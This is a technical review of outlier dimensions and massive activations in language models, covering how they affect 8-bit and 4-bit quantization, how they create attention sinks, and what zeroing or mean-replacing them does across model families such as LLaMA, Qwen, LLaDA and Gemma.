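In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) questioned whether large models must have this weakness. Meta's OPT-175B loses much of its accuracy when run in simple 8-bit arithmetic, while the similarly large BLOOM-176B loses little. Because the two models differ in many ways, the team trained its own models and varied one or two choices at a time.

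They trained versions of a 6-billion-parameter model for up to 75,000 steps with the same architecture and varied four things:

- Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training.
- Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update and is unrelated to clipping activations.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off part of each block's output during training.
- The 16-bit number format. The older fp16 format has 5 bits for the exponent and bf16 has 8, so bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes, though less finely.

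They then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits, using a separate step size for each token's activations and each column of weights, and measured the average relative change in score over eight tasks.

| Choice | Other settings | Change after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 / 0.01 / 0.001 | No gradient clipping | −0.09% / −0.26% / −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping on / off | Weight decay 0.001 | +0.41% / −1.36% |
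| Dropout 0 / 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.8 | Weight decay 0.1, gradient clipping on | +0.32% / +0.31% / −0.27% / −0.57% |
| bf16 / fp16 | Weight decay 0.1 | +0.32% / −0.76% |
| bf16 / fp16 | Weight decay 0.01 | +0.77% / −1.73% |

Strong weight decay, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16 all appear to help. The team trained models of four sizes with this combination for more than 200,000 steps. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, averaged 77.31 before quantization and 77.39 after. The models with 410 million, 6 billion and 13 billion parameters lost about half a point or less. In Dettmers and colleagues' tests, OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size to the 52-billion-parameter model, had lost 42%.

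The 52-billion-parameter model shows that size alone does not make a model fragile under quantization. The study gives weaker evidence about what does. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model, so the gains of up to 0.77% suggest that differences of this size are partly noise. The effect of weight decay also depends on the other settings, since weaker decay did slightly better with bf16 and gradient clipping. The main weakness is that no version lost more than 1.73%, so none of the four choices reproduced anything like OPT's collapse. The loss from quantization did grow during training, so a longer fp16 run might have come closer.

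Ahmadian and colleagues also found no clear correlation between the number of outlier dimensions and the loss from quantization. None of their 6-billion-parameter versions or fully trained models had a dimension that passed the test from *LLM.int8()*, so outliers of that size are avoidable. When they lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, only two models had any outlier dimensions. Their smallest fully trained model had one, and the fp16 version with weak weight decay had six, on 68% of tokens and in 66% of layers. That version also lost the most from quantization, but the versions that lost 0.76% and 1.36% had no outlier dimensions even at the lower threshold.

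They also compared normalization gains, which amplify outliers in BERT. Learned gains cannot explain OPT's fragility, because the gains in its model of about 6 billion parameters are all exactly 1, apparently by design. In one middle layer of that model, the rounding error at the attention input was still 27.7 times as large as in Cohere's model.

Newer evidence suggests that small models can also have a persistent outlier dimension. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that one dimension was the top outlier in 54% of layers in a 160-million-parameter model and in 92% of layers in a 290-million-parameter model. The larger model had worse perplexity (56 versus 41), so in this pair the outlier's spread across layers increased with size, not with prediction quality. However, the measure only ranks dimensions within each layer and doesn't require them to reach a magnitude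 of 6.

### Replacing outlying weights in LLaMA

Raman and colleagues' test of normalization gains in LLaMA-3.2-3B, described earlier, was part of a larger experiment on where a model depends on outliers. They also used the channel mean to replace outlying channels in the query, key and value matrices and in the feed-forward weights. Each control replaced the same number of randomly chosen channels. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 7.83.

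| Weights replaced with their mean | Beyond 6 SD | Beyond 4 SD | Beyond 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value: outliers | 7.84 | 7.92 | 10.97 |
| Query, key and value: random | 7.83 | 7.84 | 14.04 |
| Feed-forward: outliers | 7.83 | 7.91 | 15.38 |
| Feed-forward: random | 7.83 | 7.85 | 9.50 |

These weights are all far less sensitive than the normalization gains, where the same replacement at the lowest threshold gave 61.95. At that threshold, replacing outlying query, key and value channels does less harm than replacing random ones, so the outlying channels may be less important than ordinary ones. This comparison is uncertain because the paper reports only one number per control and no spread across random draws.

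Another experiment by Raman and colleagues suggests that the threshold picks the wrong channels. They looked for channels of the query matrix that create an outlier dimension in the queries that is not already present in the matrix's input. About 1% of the channels do this, and their weights have an unremarkable mean and standard deviation. Setting these weights to their mean raised perplexity from 6.94 to 481 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 4.36 to 775 in LLaMA-2-13B. Doing the same to a random 1% of channels raised it only to 7.17 and 4.45.

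The key matrix showed the same trend, but the value matrix did not. Queries and keys determine where attention goes, while values determine what it passes on, so the result fits the zeroing test in *LLM.int8()*, where removing outliers weakened the strongest attention weights. It is also consistent with the finding in *BERT Busters* that extreme parameters are a poor guide to which dimensions matter.

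In this experiment, the unmodified LLaMA-3.2-3B has a perplexity of 5.57 instead of 7.83, so the figures are comparable only within each test. The higher baseline looks more typical, since Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 7.81 for the same model in *OCGQuant*.

### One channel in a diffusion language model

The most extreme dependence on a single dimension so far is in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. It starts from a masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture.

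In LLaDA, channel 3848 has the largest activations at every token position through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times as large as the next largest outlier. In Llama, the largest channel changes from layer to layer. Researchers pruned the top channel in each model and tested both models on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Channel removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
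|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 3848 | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 291 | 83% | 79% |

With channel 3848 removed, LLaDA answered a question about the price of glasses by repeating the word "buy". The team compares the channel to a learned constant bias. Replacing the channel's values with their mean would test this directly, but the paper reports only the results of removing it.

Llama may still depend on its outlier dimensions, even though removing channel 291 caused only a small loss. That channel is the largest in only some layers, so removing it is a weaker test than removing one that is the largest in half the network. Dettmers and colleagues removed all of a model's outlier dimensions at once. In BERT, removing two dimensions together caused a far larger loss on the film-review task than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately.

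Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's unusual layers to the diffusion objective. To test this, they trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their training objective. As in LLaDA, the diffusion model's early layers were more alike than the other model's, but the diffusion model had no dominant channel. The team thinks it was too small, citing the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold from *LLM.int8()*. The experiment therefore supports their explanation of the similar layers but doesn't show what causes the giant outlier. Dream-7B, another diffusion model, doesn't resolve the question either, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, and its layers still resemble Qwen's.

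LLaDA is nevertheless easy to compress. Storing the weights in 3 bits lowered LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy by 1.8 points and Llama's by 64.7 points. The method quantized only weights, so it did not round the activations in channel 3848.

### Where the outliers are in Qwen3-8B

In *OSC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined each layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a more recent left-to-right model, to see how consistently outliers stay in the same channels. They counted a value as an outlier if it exceeded five times the layer's mean magnitude, a much looser rule than the one in *LLM.int8()*.

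They divided the channels into groups of 16, 32 or 64 and looked at the tokens whose largest value in a group was an outlier. They calculated how often that value fell in the group's most common outlier channel. If 100 tokens have an outlier in a group and channel 7 has the largest value on 70 of them, the score is 70%. In a group of 32, outliers that fell at random would score a little over 3%.

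| Input to | Share of outliers in the most common channel |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 60–80% |
| Attention output matrix | 40–50% |
| Feed-forward matrices that expand the vector | 60–70% |
| $W_{\text{down}}$ | 20–35% |

Outliers stay in the same channels most consistently in inputs that come directly from a normalization layer. Their channels vary much more at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. The scores stay in a similar range through most of the network, apart from local shifts such as a sharp rise at the expanding matrices in the first few layers. The same pattern appears in Llama3-8B and in the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

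The outliers at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ are also the largest. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* found the most extreme values there on most of its measures. The test from *LLM.int8()* would miss them because it skips this input.

The channels also change little from one text to another. *HiFA4* (2026) compared the top 5% of channels in the first layer of five models across eight prompts, including code, mathematics and stories. The average overlap between two prompts (shared channels divided by all channels on either list) ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, so roughly 80–94% of one prompt's list was also on the other's.

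Outlier dimensions account for a modest part of the variation in a typical model. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance on average and the top five for about 19%, though these shares differed widely between models. The calculation first subtracts each dimension's mean, so a dimension whose values are huge but nearly constant contributes little.

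Zhang and colleagues adapted mixed-precision decomposition to 4-bit arithmetic by using the fixed positions of the outliers. *LLM.int8()* searches for outliers in every input, which takes time. *OSC* looks up one channel per group in a precomputed table, sets it to zero in the 4-bit copy, and adds its contribution back in 16 bits. The input to $W_{\text{down}}$ stays in 8 bits because its outliers are too scattered for a fixed table. The scores are averages over four tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

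| Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 79.75 |
| 4 bits | 73.66 |
| 4 bits, with $W_{\text{down}}$ in 8 bits | 76.17 |
| The same, with outliers found afresh for each token | 77.45 |
| The same, with one fixed channel per group | 77.56 |

The fixed table works as well as a fresh search, although the team built it from only three 512-token text samples. The change at $W_{\text{down}}$ alone recovers more than the protected channels add at all the other inputs.

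Strong outliers do not necessarily make a model hard to quantize. Yao and colleagues found stronger outliers in Qwen3 than in Llama 3, and in Qwen3-8B they also stayed in the same few channels across tokens. Yet plain 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by only 4% in Qwen3-8B, from 9.72 to 10.07, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.24 to 6.95. In the 4-bit format they used, each group of 16 neighbouring values shares a scale, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only 15 others. They lowered the two perplexities to 9.90 and 6.75 by reordering the channels so that each strong outlier shared its group with the 15 weakest channels available, and by adjusting the weights to compensate for rounding.

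## Setting four activations in LLaMA-2 to zero or to their mean

Most of the zeroing experiments so far removed whole coordinates, on every token and usually in many layers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues altered at most four numbers in the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and let the rest of the model run as usual. That output contains about 16.8 million numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens. Setting these few values to zero destroyed the model's performance, while setting them to their averages had almost no effect.

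### Where the four values are

The team ran the model on 100 texts from RedPajama, an open collection of training data, and recorded the output of each of its 32 layers. The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. They are at coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or line break, so a text with neither mark has only two. LLaMA-2-13B has at most two, which appear at layer 4 on the first token, at coordinates 2100 and 4743.

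The values of these activations hardly depend on the input text. In the 7B model, the largest has a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest has a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean in size. In the 13B model, the means are −1,277.5 and −787.8, and the standard deviations are only about 1% of the mean. By comparison, an activation of median size in the 7B model has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

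Sun and colleagues conjecture about why the values appear in these locations. Every later token can attend to the first one, so a value stored there is available throughout the text. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. The values may appear only after layer 1 because the model must first pass the meaning of these tokens to others.

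### The two interventions

The team changed the four activations once, in the output of the layer where they first appear, setting each either to zero or to its average over 100 RedPajama texts. They measured perplexity on WikiText, C4 and PG-19 (a collection of books), and average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
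|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, because three of them offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. With the massive activations set to zero, both models do no better than chance. The 7B model's infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow. The 13B model's perplexity of 5,729 is finite but still too high for the model to be useful. For comparison, giving all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000.

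As a control, the team zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. But the control changes each activation by only about 0.2, while the main experiment changes one of the four activations by more than 2,500, so the comparison doesn't show whether the positions matter or only the size of the change. Replacing the four activations with their means partly addresses this problem, because it typically changes the largest one by around 100 and still does no harm.

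A second group got the same result with a modified test. Sun and colleagues had left out the start-of-text token that normally precedes a LLaMA-2 prompt, although they checked that adding it doesn't move the massive activations in the 7B and 13B models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) included the token in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They also objected that the original code took the positions for mean replacement from one short sentence, so they located the massive activations in 100 RedPajama texts. They averaged the values at the first token separately from those at later tokens, because the two differ greatly in size. In LLaMA-2-7B, setting the values to zero raised WikiText perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977, while setting them to their means left it at 5.13. The team also found models in which setting the values to zero is harmless.

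A model performs well only if each massive activation stays near its own average, so it matters which mean replaces it. Raman and colleagues replaced the massive activations in the feed-forward output of LLaMA-2-13B with the mean of the whole tensor, which is close to zero because nearly all the other values are small. Perplexity on C4 rose from 6.4 to 6,469, almost as much as with zeroing (7,128).

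The model depends on these values being present, but not on how they vary between texts. Replacing them with their means removes any information they carry about a particular text, without hurting performance. The collapse after zeroing therefore can't come from losing that information. In Li and Janson's terms, nearly all of it is spoofing, because the later layers receive a first-token representation unlike any that occurred in training.

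Replacing the four activations with their means changes them by a few percent, and setting them to zero changes them by 100%. Neither intervention tests a change in between, so the results do not show how large the activations must be for the model to work normally.

### How a huge value becomes a constant

RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root mean square, which the huge values dominate. Sun and colleagues found that after this division, only two coordinates of the vector are clearly different from zero. The next block's input therefore contains almost none of the information about the token that the early layers had computed.

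RMSNorm's division by the root mean square also removes differences in the size of the outliers. The four largest magnitudes in the paper's LLaMA-2-7B example are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio is 1.69 between the first two and 1.68 between the last two, so the pairs most likely belong to two different tokens. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. With 4,096 coordinates, the first pair gives a root mean square of 47.6, and RMSNorm turns the two values into 55.1 and 32.5 (before the gain). The second pair gives a root mean square of 14.6, and its values become 55.0 and 32.7. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector for both tokens, even though one token's outliers are about three times as large as the other's.

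Measurements in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* support this. The vectors of such tokens in LLaMA-2-7B vary before the block that creates the massive activations, but their cosine similarity approaches 1 afterwards. Another reason for the first token's vector to be constant is that a token in LLaMA can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so nothing later in the text can affect the first token's vector.

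Each attention head then multiplies this nearly constant vector by its key matrix and gets a nearly constant key. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the keys of these tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA-2-7B. A head can therefore easily learn queries that point toward these keys.

The attraction comes from direction and not from length. A dot product can be written as

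$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the query and the key. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the three factors in LLaMA-3-8B. The first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than other tokens' vectors, but its keys are shorter. It still gets the highest scores because the angle between its key and the other tokens' queries is small.

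The softmax exponentiates scores, so a token with a modestly higher score can receive most of the attention. In LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary pairs of tokens tend to have negative scores from layer 3 on, while the scores for the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Suppose a token can attend to 200 ordinary tokens, each with a score of −6, and one sink with a score of 1. The exponentials are about 0.0025 for each ordinary token and 2.7 for the sink, so the sink receives about 85% of the attention.

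Most attention heads have sinks of this kind. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having one if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In texts of 64 tokens, this was true of 92% of heads in both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. With random tokens, the figure for the 7B model was still 90%, so the sink doesn't depend on meaningful text.

But when the text was a single token repeated 64 times, the figure fell to zero. The team proved that this happens because every token starts with the same vector. Each head then averages identical values, so all positions still have identical vectors after every layer. They all have massive activations, and no key differs from the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism because repeating the token removes the sink without altering the model.

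Most of the attention therefore goes to tokens that contribute very little. The first token's value vectors are also much shorter than those of other tokens. Sun and colleagues split the output of attention for token $k$ into two sums:

$$\text{output}_k=\sum_{i\in C}p_i^k\,v_i+\sum_{i\notin C}p_i^k\,v_i$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations, $v_i$ is a token's value vector and $p_i^k$ is the attention that token $k$ pays to it. The team plotted the first sum for several short texts, such as "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in layers 3, 15 and 30. Within a layer, it was nearly the same for every token and every text, so it works like a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. LLaMA's attention blocks have no such parameter, and the team concluded that the model uses the first token and the first full stop to produce one. When they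 later trained a small model with learned biases of this kind, it developed no massive activations.

The value vector is closer to constant than the whole sum is, because the attention $p_i^k$ can vary. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the strength of the sink differed between prompts in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small open model. A head that gives 95% of its attention to the sink multiplies its attention-weighted average of the non-sink tokens' values by 0.05, while a head that gives the sink 50% multiplies it by 0.5. The head can therefore control how much it changes the residual stream by adjusting its attention to the sink.

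### Does the sink depend on the massive activations?

The evidence so far is mostly correlational. To test for cause and effect, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activations from forming in LLaMA-3-8B by removing the first layer's feed-forward output from the start-of-text token, while keeping its attention output. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to hundreds of times their length. The share of heads with a sink, normally between 85% and 100%, fell to zero throughout the network. The intervention removes the whole output vector, not just its extreme coordinates, so something else in that vector could have contributed.

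Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, set the three coordinates with massive activations to zero, or to their median in each layer, before and after every layer and on every token. Li calls this clamping, but it is not clipping. In LLaMA-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. Attention to the current token and to the previous one barely changed (from 4.7% to 4.4% and from 4.6% to 4.0%), so the attention lost by the first token spread over the rest of the text. Changing three random coordinates had no visible effect.

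Both tests support the claim that LLaMA models use massive activations to create attention sinks. A separate question is whether losing the sinks explains the loss of accuracy, and some of the best evidence on this comes from the work that first identified attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that researchers wanted to process long texts efficiently by storing the keys and values of recent tokens only. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens were no longer stored, and keeping four of them brought it back down. Losing access to the sink was therefore enough to ruin the predictions, even though nobody had altered an activation in the residual stream.

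Li's results for other models show that losing the attention sink can't be the only cause of damage. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the same operation left the sinks intact. Attention to the first token went from 54.7% to 55.0% in GPT-2 and from 64.0% to 71.3% in Pythia, but the cross-entropy loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 and from 3.4 to 9.2, respectively. In LLaMA-3-8B, the loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, worse than the 11.8 that uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give. Changing random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any of the three models. Li used only eight short texts and changed these coordinates on all tokens, so the harm could partly come from tokens that never had massive activations. Still, a drop in accuracy after such a change does not by itself prove that the sink has disappeared.

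Other models form sinks without massive activations. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RMSNorm replaced by a simple squashing function applied to each number separately. Its largest activation was 47 instead of 1,416, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. They see this as a challenge to the idea that normalization produces the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports similar models but concludes that a network trained without the usual normalization learns another way to single out the first token. This second reading fits the evidence better, because a model that learned a different solution can't show which one LLaMA-2 uses. LLaMA-2's weights are fixed, so it can't switch to another solution when an experimenter zeroes the activations.

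*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sink back, even with the massive activations fully suppressed. According to the paper, the sink limits mixing among ordinary tokens, and the massive activations keep the sink token's content from mixing into the others. The small value vector would then be essential to the mechanism rather than a by-product. If the first token added a large amount of ordinary content to every other token's vector, that content could disturb the queries that the next layer's sink relies on.

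### What the constant is for

One common view, mentioned earlier for BERT's separator token, is that a sink gives a head somewhere to put its attention when no token is relevant. A token with a tiny value vector suits this purpose well. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes a competing view, in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. The LLaMA-2 results are evidence against the massive activations playing this role, because replacing them with their means would have erased any information they held. The results don't rule out storage in other coordinates of the same tokens, though RMSNorm leaves little of those coordinates for the next block to use.

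The small value vector may also do something. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that attention weights and vector lengths alone can't show what a token contributes, because vectors can also cancel. They measure a token's contribution to an attention output $o_i$ as

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ and $\tilde v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix. The contributions to one output add up to 1, and a negative one means that the token pulls against the result. In models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points away from those of the other tokens. Cunningham and Cirone conclude that the sink actively cancels some of the weak, scattered signals that a head picks up from tokens it barely attends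 to. This is compatible with a constant bias, but the bias would have a useful direction as well as being small.

Sinks also seem to help with short-range prediction. For *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in which positions counted toward the training loss. When positions 1 to 4,096 counted, the measured share of sinks was 46.0%. When only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, it fell to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. The share fell even though the largest activation grew about tenfold, from 3,818 to 38,470. This fits the arithmetic above, because once a few coordinates dominate the divisor, making them larger barely changes what the next block receives.

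Massive activations may have a further role during training. Models learn by passing error signals, called gradients, backwards through the layers. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks concentrate these signals on a few tokens and that massive activations keep them under control. It proves that RMSNorm can amplify a gradient by at most its largest gain divided by the root mean square of its input:

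$$\lVert J(x)\rVert\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

The gradient passed back through a token with a root mean square of 46 is therefore much smaller than through an ordinary token. This could help explain why the values become so large, even though smaller ones would give the next block nearly the same input. It can't explain the collapse after zeroing, because no gradients are computed when a trained model processes text.

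### What a cap would do

Sun and colleagues tested zeroing and mean replacement, not clipping. The table gives a rough calculation, again not from their paper, of how a cap of 100 would change the first token's input to the next block. It uses the average outliers in LLaMA-2-7B and assumes the other coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4, which is plausible given their median magnitude of 0.2.

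| The two outliers | Root mean square | Outliers after RMSNorm | An ordinary 0.2 after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (2,557 and 1,507) | 46 | 55 and 32 | 0.004 |
| Capped at 100 each | 2.2 | 45 and 45 | 0.09 |
| Set to zero | 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

A cap of 100 makes the token's other coordinates about 20 times larger, while zeroing makes them over 100 times larger. The capped vector still resembles the original because its two outliers account for about 97% of the squared length, compared with more than 99.9% before. The main change is in the ratio of the first outlier to the second, which falls from 1.7 to 1 and turns the vector by roughly 15 degrees. Zeroing removes the whole pattern that the later key matrices respond to. The cap might therefore preserve much of the sink, even though it removes 96% of the largest value.

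A much lower cap would probably act like zeroing. Gong and colleagues found severe damage when they clipped LLaMA models at three standard deviations above the mean. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that threshold would be only about 2.6 in the output of this layer of LLaMA-2-7B. Two outliers clipped to that value would make up about 2% of the token's squared length, so they would no longer have much effect on the divisor.

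*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that in a pre-norm model, a late block cancels the massive activations by adding similar values with the opposite sign. If someone capped the activation of 2,557 at 100 in layer 2 and the late block still added about −2,500, the first token would enter the last layer with a large negative outlier. Capping the residual stream after every layer would limit this error but change the model in more places.

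## Removing massive activations from other model families

Owen and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-2 experiments, which covered two models, on 18 models from eight families. They set the massive activations to zero or to their means, only in the layer output where they first appeared. Zeroing raised perplexity by many orders of magnitude in some models and barely changed it in others. Later experiments that removed the values at other points, or at every layer, sometimes gave a different result for the same model.

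### Eighteen models under one test

The table shows perplexity on WikiText, with a start-of-text token before each text. It leaves out LLaMA-2-7B, which the previous section covered. The second column shows whether each model's feed-forward networks are gated, as in LLaMA.

| Model | Gated | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
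| Mistral-7B | Yes | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Yes | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | Yes | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Yes | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | No | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | No | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Yes | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 |
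| Phi-4 | Yes | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | No | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | No | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | No | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Yes | 5.76 | no massive activations | – |

Replacing the massive activations with their means changes perplexity by at most 0.3% in every model. The massive activations therefore act as constants in all these families, as they do in LLaMA-2. The models differ in how much they depend on the constant at the point where the team removed it.

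No simple property separates the fragile models from the robust ones. Gating doesn't explain the results, because four of the five ungated models lose little while the fifth, Falcon-7B, has a tenfold rise in perplexity. Phi-4 and three of the Gemma models are gated and also lose little. Size doesn't explain them either, because Gemma 3 is robust to zeroing at 1 and 12 billion parameters but not at 4 billion.

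WikiText makes some models look more robust than they are. On the books in PG-19, zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-1B from 16.56 to 21.01 (27%) and that of Falcon-2-11B from 9.87 to 11.86 (20%). Phi-2 is a weak example of robustness because its perplexity was already 64 before any change. That high starting value may come from testing it on 4,096-token texts, twice the length it was built for. The clearest cases of robustness are OPT-6.7B, GPT-2 and Gemma-3-12B, whose perplexity rose by less than 2% on all three text collections.

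### Abrupt and gradual growth

Owen and colleagues found one weak pattern relating a model's fragility to how its largest activation changes with depth. Models tend to be fragile if this value rises abruptly in the first few layers, stays nearly constant and falls abruptly at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. Zeroing massive activations does moderate damage to Falcon-7B, where the rise and fall are large but slightly more gradual. It does little damage to Falcon-2-11B, where the value rises in several steps through the middle layers. Gemma-7B is an exception, because zeroing ruins it even though its largest activation spikes in the last layer instead of falling.

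The pattern may partly result from how the test works. If the massive activations appear in a single step, zeroing them there removes nearly all of them. If they build up over many layers, the test zeroes them soon after they pass 100, and later layers can still add most of their final size. Phi-2 and OPT, which lost nothing, are the paper's two examples of gradual growth.

An experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports this explanation. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing the first token's feed-forward output at one stage only partly reduced that token's dominance over the rest of the layer's activations, while removing it at every stage eliminated the dominance. A single intervention can therefore leave much of the outlier in place, so a small loss of accuracy afterward doesn't show that the model could do without all of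 it.

But this can't explain every result. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B, the largest activation also keeps growing with depth, yet zeroing it a single time raised perplexity 13-fold and 25-fold, respectively.

Owen and colleagues did not test any Qwen models, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In that model, massive activations appear abruptly at the first token in one layer and then stay nearly constant through the middle of the network. Shi, Wang and colleagues zeroed a share of that token's coordinates in a fine-tuned version of the model, using three methods to choose which ones. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, usually with four answer choices, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work.

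| Coordinates set to zero | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.69% | 80.30% |
| Largest activations | 29.10% | 49.24% |
| Random | 57.52% | 56.02% |
| Largest normalization gains, at the attention input | 87.54% | 81.03% |

Zeroing the largest activations brings both scores close to chance, as the abrupt rise would suggest. The random control also does a lot of damage, unlike the controls in earlier experiments. The earlier controls changed only a few values, but this one covers a fixed share of all the coordinates and will sometimes include the massive ones.

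Some changes to the same token do no harm. In the last row of the table, zeroing coordinates selected by their gain, and only in the normalized copy that attention receives, slightly improved both scores. The improvement on ARC-Challenge is ten questions out of 1,172.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the largest activations in three small models, including an image classifier. They zeroed six activations in Pythia-160M and four in each of the other two models.

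| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Largest set to zero | Random set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 71.88% | 59.38% | 71.72% |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | 63.48% | 25.98% | 63.67% |
| Pythia-160M | 41.21% | 21.09% | 40.55% |

Setting the largest activations to zero also made the models easier to mislead. When the team made small changes to the input that were designed to cause errors, the share of the Shakespeare model's predictions that stayed the same fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. The team argues that massive activations keep a network's internal values far from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so small changes to the input have less effect. But zeroing also more than halved the model's accuracy, and a badly damaged model may give unstable predictions for other reasons.

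### The start-of-text token

Owen and colleagues ran every test with and without the start-of-text token. For most models, the token made almost no difference to perplexity when the model was unmodified. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 7.26 with the token and 7.28 without it, and Mistral-7B scored 4.99 and 5.00. Zeroing the massive activations ruined both models with or without the token.

The start-of-text token may make no difference to Mistral-7B because the model's massive activations can appear elsewhere. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that without the token, they appear at the first full stop. When the text begins with the token, they appear there and not at the full stop. When the researchers inserted the token after the first full stop, they appeared at both. Sun and colleagues saw a partial shift of the same kind in Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company.

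The Gemma models depend much more on the token. The table compares the effects of leaving it out and of zeroing the massive activations.

| WikiText perplexity | With token | With token, massive activations set to zero | Without token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 311 million |
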